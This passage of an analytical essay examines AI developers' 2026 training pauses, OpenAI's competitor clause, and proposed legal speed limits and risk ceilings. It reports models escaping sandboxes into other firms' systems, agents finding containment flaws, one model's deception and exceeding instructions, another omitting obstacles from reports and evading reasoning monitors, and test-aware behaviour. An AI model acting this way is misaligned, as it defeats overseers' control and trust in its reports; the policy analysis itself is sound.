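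Over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped releasing models would soon be selling an old product, and customers could easily go elsewhere. But a short delay would lose Anthropic less than that share of its revenue, because many buyers of a new Claude model were using the old one the week before and might have kept using it if the new one had come out later.

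According to thezvi, revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. If growth continued at that rate, a delay that pushed all later revenue back by six weeks would lower revenue in each later quarter by roughly 16 per cent, or $2.6 billion on a quarter of $16.8 billion. At the second quarter's growth rate of 145 per cent, the reduction would be 34 per cent.

This estimate is too high if Anthropic can catch up or if some of its growth doesn't depend on new models, and too low if some customers leave permanently. It also leaves out the cost of computing. According to Observer, Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay most of this whether or not it trains a model, though it can use idle machines to serve customers or do safety research. Large fixed bills like these make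 it more tempting to resume early.

The loss would have come later in any case, because Anthropic released its autumn models on schedule and the postponed model might not have earned anything for months. The company therefore began selling its shares before anyone could see how the delay had affected its revenue.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. If the company had about 13 billion shares, as the valuation in its prospectus implied, this added about $190 billion to its value. That is about 70 times the quarterly loss in the rough calculation, so the prospect of training one model six weeks later can hardly explain the increase.

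Purchases by index funds are a better explanation for the price rise. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, an index compiler, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds tracking them to buy the shares. The price was up by only about 7 per cent in the morning. Since October, investors had also been able to read about a delay of more than a month, so only its exact length was new. The funds' purchases could have exaggerated investors' approval of the delay, or hidden a fall in price that the delay would otherwise have caused.

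## OpenAI's competitor clause and its pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected rivals to carry on while it stopped. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had responded to the same worry by writing an exception into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if another developer lacks comparable ones. There is no sign that it has used this exception. In 2026 it stopped or delayed work several times, twice after its models got out of restricted environments.

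### Two levels of danger

The framework deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three kinds of AI capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training real help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without a person |
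| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |

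When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect it against theft. In biology and cybersecurity, it must also make the model resistant to misuse before releasing it. If OpenAI prepares these safeguards in time, it never has to stop work. The Critical level is stricter. OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified the standards those safeguards have to meet. In April 2025 it had not specified them, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

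OpenAI's staff test each new model, and a score above a preset level suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the chief executive also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. The trigger is therefore not binding, because he can waive it unless the board steps in.

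In late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed the most serious risks and divided its duties among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times. The formal rules for making decisions stayed the same.

### The exception for careless rivals

The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, on four conditions:

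- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to show that they are.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new text, mentions only rivals that release such a model. The clause itself also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. Outsiders can't examine those, so OpenAI would have trouble confirming that their safeguards were weak, and the public would have trouble checking OpenAI's claim.

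The condition about overall risk matters most. In the alarm example, continuing past a real danger does $400 million of harm, and a pause costs $80 million at high pressure. If a careless rival would cause 80 per cent of that harm anyway, a pause prevents only $80 million of harm, which equals its cost. In this example, a careless rival therefore justifies the exception only if it would cause more than 80 per cent of the harm.

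This is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If OpenAI's model refuses to help a criminal but an equally capable model will, the refusal prevents little. It is much less plausible when the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because a second poorly controlled model adds a second source of accidents, however careless the first developer was. The clause covers both cases, and OpenAI decides whether the overall risk would rise.

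OpenAI also confirms the rival's behaviour and compares the two sets of safeguards itself, and nobody outside the company has to check its findings. In the theory of escape clauses, an exception works best when somebody else checks the facts or when the manager faces a penalty for using it. OpenAI does face a kind of penalty, because it has to admit publicly that it has lowered its standards, but this would deter the company only if the embarrassment outweighed what it stood to gain from an early release.

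Rivals' behaviour can also affect a release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a release has adequate safeguards, it considers the risk from other companies' models and the public evidence of how well those companies safeguard them. The group could accept weaker safeguards on that basis, and OpenAI would not have to make the public statement that the clause requires.

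### Whether every firm could use it

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. Two firms with this clause both score 90, and a third firm, whose safeguards score 40, releases a dangerous model. The two careful firms are then allowed to drop to 41 if they judge that this adds little to the overall risk. They can't go lower, since each must stay above the careless firm. The clause therefore limits the decline, but it may still lead every firm to fall almost to the level of the worst one.

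The decline can go further if firms overrate their own safeguards. Suppose there is no third firm, and the other two each score 90 but rate themselves 10 points too high. The first sees itself at 100 and its rival at 90, decides the rival's safeguards are not comparable, and cuts its own to 81, which it sees as 91. The second now sees 81 against its own 100 and cuts to 72. After three cuts each, the firms are at 45 and 36, although both were careful at the start and each believes it is still the safer one. An outside body that scored both firms on the same scale would have prevented the first cut.

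Critics had expected such a decline. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saying "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its testing commitments but was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

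*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, offers the best defence of the clause. It argues that a promise to disclose lower standards is better than no promise, and that the clause may make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Its author doubts that OpenAI would stay safer than the other developer, and thinks the framework is too weak to constrain the company in any case. This view seems about right. A company that can rewrite its rules doesn't need an exception to relax them, so the clause removes little protection, and it adds a duty to disclose the change.

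OpenAI has apparently never made the public acknowledgement the clause requires. When it released its most dangerous model in September 2026, it justified the decision by the strength of its own safeguards rather than a rival's weakness. This is good evidence that it had not formally invoked the clause, but rivals' behaviour may still have affected which safeguards the advisory group considered good enough.

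The clause also still seems to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties published in May 2026, left the older framework as the foundation of the company's approach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way. As of 28 September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the documents it thought developers should complete before continuing a training run. The safety report for its November models, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still used the High and Critical levels.

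### What stopped in 2026, and why

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | When | Main cause | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Incident in July | Yes |
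| Work on the Astra model that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August | Written threshold, on preliminary evidence | Largely, but some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Executive judgement after the incident and the early findings on Astra | Yes |
| General access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities | From its launch on 3 September | Written threshold | No general release; OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders |
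| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Incident in September | Yes |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Executive judgement of poor test results | A newer model came out instead |

The July incident began when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the training environment and widen their monitoring. OpenAI was responding to a failure of its containment, and no capability threshold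 required these steps.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the written threshold for the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not yet made a final determination but had paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

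OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development once the company forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, so OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed that threshold. The framework also calls for a halt to development at that level until the company has specified standards for such a model, but OpenAI let Astra work continue if it met the company's new requirements. OpenAI wrote stricter requirements during August and then judged for itself that it had met them. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and announced at the same time that the safeguards were good enough for release. The formal finding therefore restricted who could use Astra's abilities but did not stop any work.

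The case for release rested mainly on OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But thezvi writes that Astra was highly aware of when it was being tested, sometimes without showing it, so it may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

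The largest training run stayed on hold until the new requirements were in place. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that people could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took. Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the decision sound more personal. SmarterX, a business blog, quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". A board or regulator could check whether a training run met Glaese's requirements, but nobody could check Altman's condition because it depended on what he felt.

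OpenAI also created a new and much smaller trigger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring system pages staff when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the staff who want to continue, which the earlier calculations supported. The rule also causes little disruption, because a false alarm interrupts only one activity and not the whole company.

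In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's later account, dates this to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. They did not find an easy route that they could also hide from the monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

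The alarm was therefore justified, at least in that the containment had further holes. It is harder to judge whether training had to stop for 11 days to fix them. No outsider confirmed that the repairs were sufficient before work resumed. Three weeks later, two groups of evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

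With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for the following month. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The framework's two levels are based on what a model can do and set no maximum for deception, so outsiders cannot know how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than a model OpenAI would have released.

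OpenAI released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. thezvi quotes the company's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept these results and reject those of GPT-6.1. Without a published standard, nobody else can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or OpenAI had become more willing to release.

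OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, cites the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company pacing its releases. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that this was not a commitment to stop.

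### What the delays may have cost

The pauses in August and September lasted 14 and 11 days, or 25 of the 92 days from July to September. That total overstates the lost time to the extent that other work continued, since the first pause covered only models meant for release. However, OpenAI held back its largest run for longer than 25 days. Astra was still unreleased on 7 August and came out on 3 September, so the finding about its abilities can't have delayed it by more than 27 days. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned from the model between some day in October and 17 November, which is 17 to 47 days.

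The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's research more than the pauses did. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the company has a fixed amount of computing power for both, it can do only 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, as much of that work as before. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing 61 days, more than twice the combined length of the two pauses. A faithful manager might well accept this, because monitoring makes later pauses shorter and less frequent.

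OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and two more models on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2. In those weeks, customers who wanted the newest model had a reason to consider Anthropic's. OpenAI was also comparing its models with its rival's. Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI changed several test results in its announcement of Astra after publishing them, and that some of the new figures made Astra look better and Anthropic's models look worse.

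Revenue and user numbers can't measure the loss directly, because the pauses affected models that OpenAI had not yet begun to sell. The calculation used for Anthropic's delay can give a rough estimate of its possible size. If 25 days of paused training delay all later revenue by 25 days, revenue in each later quarter is about 3 per cent lower if it grows by 10 per cent a quarter, and about 10 per cent lower if it grows by 45 per cent, as Anthropic's did in the summer. Both figures are probably too high, because engineers can make up some of the time.

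Estimating what would have happened without the pauses is harder still. OpenAI had not announced a date for Astra, so even the length of the delay is uncertain. Some of the security work would have been necessary anyway, and doing it later might have taken longer. If OpenAI had kept training as usual after its models broke into other firms' systems, it might also have lost customers or been ordered to stop. Anthropic is a poor comparison because it had its own incidents and delays and released its models on a different schedule. Nobody can observe the accidents that the pauses may have prevented.

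None of these losses resulted from a binding commitment, because OpenAI's leaders chose every pause and could have ended it. The closest thing to a test is to estimate what a binding version of the Critical trigger would have added. If it had stopped all work on Astra from 7 August until the new requirements were in place for the largest run on 28 August, the stoppage would have lasted 21 days. The largest run was on hold throughout that period anyway, so the extra loss would have been work on the smaller Astra projects that already met the new security requirements, which OpenAI allowed to continue.

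## Limits that would bind every AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI could end their pauses whenever they chose, and rivals kept working during them. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A legal limit on every developer would prevent firms from ending a pause at will and require their rivals to pause too. In the alarm example, a firm's loss from a pause falls from $80 million to $40 million if its rival must pause at the same alarm.

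Companies cannot easily arrange a limit that binds every AI developer by themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early proposal, extended the trigger to every developer. A developer whose model failed a set of safety tests would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. No firm would get ahead during a pause, but every firm would have to stop for the others' false alarms. Suppose five developers each have one alarm a year, at different times. With the figures from the alarm example, a firm that pauses only for its own alarm loses $80 million, while one that pauses for all five loses 5 × $40 million = $200 million. Most later proposals instead limit how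 fast all developers may go.

### Four ways to slow the leading companies

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers the US government four options. The group is confident that strict limits should begin at about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether the limits should start sooner.

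The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. They could not train stronger models, but they could stockpile training data. The group sees the pause as a stopgap.

Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Most research involves both safety and capability, so auditors would have trouble telling them apart. They could check instead that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its own models would then be giving competitors the results of work it had paid for.

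The 70 per cent share would be a large change. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that, according to one leading developer's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That developer would have to more than double the share it spends on serving them.

The group would choose between minimum shares and a lag on research models. Under a lag, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The lag would also delay when a model with harmful goals could sabotage the design of its successor.

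The last option is a ceiling on risk. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and might require the result to stay below 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if governments can carry it out well, but admits that a 1 per cent limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing.

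Of the four options, a ceiling on risk leaves managers the most freedom. A company could keep advancing if it made a strong case that its work was safe, or if it lowered its risk by switching to slower but safer methods. It could also withdraw a misbehaving model without stopping its other work. The ceiling resembles the cap in the delegation models, below which managers choose freely, but it depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. For that reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommended using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on those thresholds for decisions. They also warned that a risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, which is the pressure Karnofsky described inside Anthropic.

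### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help make later models more capable. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the proposed legal wait.

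The wait is a short version of the nine-month lag, and its effect depends on how much each model speeds up research. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 48 days, the interval between Anthropic's autumn releases, and each new model makes its researchers 10 per cent faster. A 60-day wait keeps the researchers about 1.25 models behind, so they work about 11 per cent more slowly than they would without the wait. A 90-day wait slows them by about 16 per cent. If each model made them 50 per cent faster, the 60-day wait would slow them by about 40 per cent and the 90-day wait by about 53 per cent.

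A fixed wait is therefore mild while AI contributes little to research and becomes severe as it contributes more, without any official having to estimate the danger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that better AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, though this feedback appears to be strengthening. If they are right, a wait would harm developers less now than later, and Congress could pass it before anyone agreed on how near the danger was.

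| Proposal | What fires it | Who observes it | What managers can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | A government order | Auditors, who check that all computing power serves customers | Products, prices and customers |
| Minimum shares | Nothing further once the rule is in force, though the government may adjust the shares | Auditors inside the company | Which safety research to do, and how to use the remaining 5 per cent |
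| Nine-month lag | The end of each model's training | Auditors, who check which models the researchers use | Releases, budgets and research with older models |
| Monthly risk ceiling | An estimate above the limit | Several outside assessors | Any plan that keeps the estimate below the limit |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | The end of a frontier model's training | Evaluators inside the company, with an agency able to extend the wait | Much the same as under the lag |

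A lag and a wait both depend on definitions. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and which tasks count as AI research, and a company might describe a new model as a minor update to avoid the wait. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a rule closer to an ordinary trigger. It would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and computing power from that research to customer services or safety work. Research below its threshold could continue as before.

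### Whether a risk ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A government that slows its own companies also has to consider how long it can afford to do so. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether it can guarantee both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. In this model, a developer divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with a monthly hazard rate of

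hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger from using the current model for a month, and k is the danger added by each step to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that each increase of about 0.69 halves the hazard. Slower development lowers the monthly danger from new steps, but the company still takes all of those steps eventually and spends more months exposed to h along the way. Delay therefore does much good only if it produces safety knowledge.

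The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan sets the ceiling at a combined hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 per cent each. The deadline allows a 12-month delay, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.

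Four steps show what the two limits require together:

1. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing a hazard by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. All of them take about 17 months (17.2 before rounding).
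4. Since 30 months are available, safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the example assumes.

Below 0.57, no plan can satisfy both promises. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, each halving would take almost six months and the whole task would take about 34 months.

The minimum productivity also depends on the length of the lead. If China could catch up in 8 months instead of 12, only 26 months would be available and the minimum would rise to 0.66. With a lead of two years, the minimum would fall to 0.41.

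Meeting the minimum is not enough, because a company that puts all its computing power into safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore constructs a plan in which the company does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original 18-month development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This plan meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

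At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but would lose only 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because services grow so quickly that, at full speed, the first two years supply only about 7 per cent of the five-year total. Few companies with large computing bills could survive 30 months without sales, so a government would have to support them or choose a gentler plan.

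A less restrictive plan is possible if the government can rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed. The company then needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and afterwards devotes about 39 per cent of its computing power to customers. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The risk is again 8 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore make the limits much easier for companies and customers to bear.

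All of these numbers rest on judgements. Nobody has measured how far a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that limits on risk could reduce that chance from 75 to about 40 per cent. The 75 per cent is also disputed, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the true figure were 25 per cent and the ceiling stayed at 0.049, about 3.6 halvings would be enough, and the minimum productivity would drop to about 0.35. The calculation is more useful for showing what a government would need to know than for predicting whether its promises would succeed.

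A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it appears to. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed. The risk in the plan above is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A limit on total risk over the whole period would be a clearer promise to the public.

### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

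Under a risk ceiling, a company has to slow down until its work is safe enough, however long that takes. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares, lags and waiting periods produce the same dates whatever safety research achieves, but the level of danger then depends on how productive that research is. Governments will prefer fixed dates if they most fear losing to a rival, and the ceiling if they most fear a disaster, provided someone can estimate the hazard.

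Rules with fixed dates can do harm. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that used the whole year of delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag that did the same would raise it by 16.8 points. The company would spend longer with dangerous models without learning to control them, and a lag adds most of that time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The 60-to-90-day wait works the same way but is much shorter than the 21-month lag behind this result. The result assumes that the danger ends once the final model exists. If the danger continued, knowledge gained late would be worth more.

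A 12-month pause at the beginning, by contrast, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company's computing power keeps growing and lets it pass through the most dangerous stages faster afterwards. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If very fast progress is dangerous in itself, the pause may not be beneficial.

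The two sources also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time near the end, when the risk from going too quickly is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that an early pause is usually better because the results of research done then protect every later model. Waiting is clearly better only if later models make safety research much more productive and early results lose much of their value. If research is three times as productive at the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best 12-month pause starts after about nine months. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 per cent to 27.

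Some limits need not delay development. In the companion paper on computing power, Gan considers moving some capacity from customers to safety research while capability research keeps its share. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of their services during the 18 months, and safety research gets more of the computing power early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. No model is delayed, so foreign rivals gain no time. A company that did this alone could lose customers to competitors, so the rule would have to cover every company.

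In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who does not know how a company will learn about a technology's dangers. The company may learn by using the technology more, which could make a harmful expansion irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Among the rules that give this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later, so the regulator does not need to bind itself in advance. This avoids the problem that Kydland and Prescott identified.

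Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem supports the general idea of letting a technology grow at a limited rate while people learn about it, instead of choosing between full speed and a complete stop. It does not directly justify Amodei's wait, because their limit applies to the scaling itself, while a company could obey the wait and still scale up quickly by buying more computing power.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

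California and the European Union have made some AI companies' promises enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to state in advance which risks they would accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company that matched Anthropic's revenue from the third quarter of 2026 in all four quarters of a year could be fined up to about $2 billion.

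Fines of that size could change a firm's decision, but California's are probably too small to do so. In the alarm example at high pressure, a firm gains $20 million by continuing past a real danger, so a single $1 million penalty would not stop it. Bad publicity and later lawsuits might deter the firm more.

Both systems also let each company set much of the standard it must meet, so they do little to remove the disadvantage of being strict. A developer that promises to pause at a clear threshold can break the law by continuing, a risk it could mostly avoid by promising only to "consider" a pause. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less or to use vaguer language.

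There is clearer evidence that companies are writing separate documents for the law than that the law is leading them to weaken their promises. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that the company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary. OpenAI also has a document on its legal duties separate from its Preparedness Framework. Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it mainly cited other reasons. Testing whether the law made frameworks vaguer would require comparing their wording before and after it took effect, including frameworks from developers the law does not cover.

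Separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary goals can be useful, because a company may set more ambitious goals if missing them brings no penalty. But the law then protects the public only as far as the compliance document does. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

Legislators could reduce this problem by setting the minimum standard themselves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals include mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block models that fail independent safety tests. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also argues that compliance should not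 protect a company from being sued for carelessness. This would combine regulation with liability, which Shavell's analysis generally favours.

### Foreign rivals, mistaken regulators and protected incumbents

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described that call as an attempt to protect Washington's monopoly. An international agreement would be the best solution, but it could take years.

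The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has time to slow down. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American methods. It also argues that a fast American developer with poor security may produce a model for China to steal. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the US government could relax the limits.

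The point about theft is the most persuasive part of this reply, because a country gains no lead from a model that its rival can copy at once. The plan to relax the limits is an escape clause, and it would work only if officials could tell how advanced Chinese models were. American companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the threat, so someone who does not profit from the decision should make it, as with any waiver. Amodei also supports keeping advanced chips from China. If that lengthened the American lead, there would be more time for safety research.

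Officials can also make mistakes, and under a common limit each mistake affects every developer at once. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this criticism. It warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and considers limits on computing power harder to abuse because they apply equally to all companies.

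A waiting period leaves officials even less to decide, unless they can extend it. AstraZeneca's American trial stayed paused for 41 days after British regulators let the British trial restart, and an agency that could keep extending a 90-day wait might similarly delay a whole industry. Congress would have to say how long an extension could last and what happens if the agency reaches no decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a power to stop work should also be tested under independent observation before anyone relies on it.

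Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In Gan's scenario, even the plan that keeps both promises leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, which gives these critics some support. But the objection about China applies most strongly to a permanent national ban, because any rival would have time to catch up.

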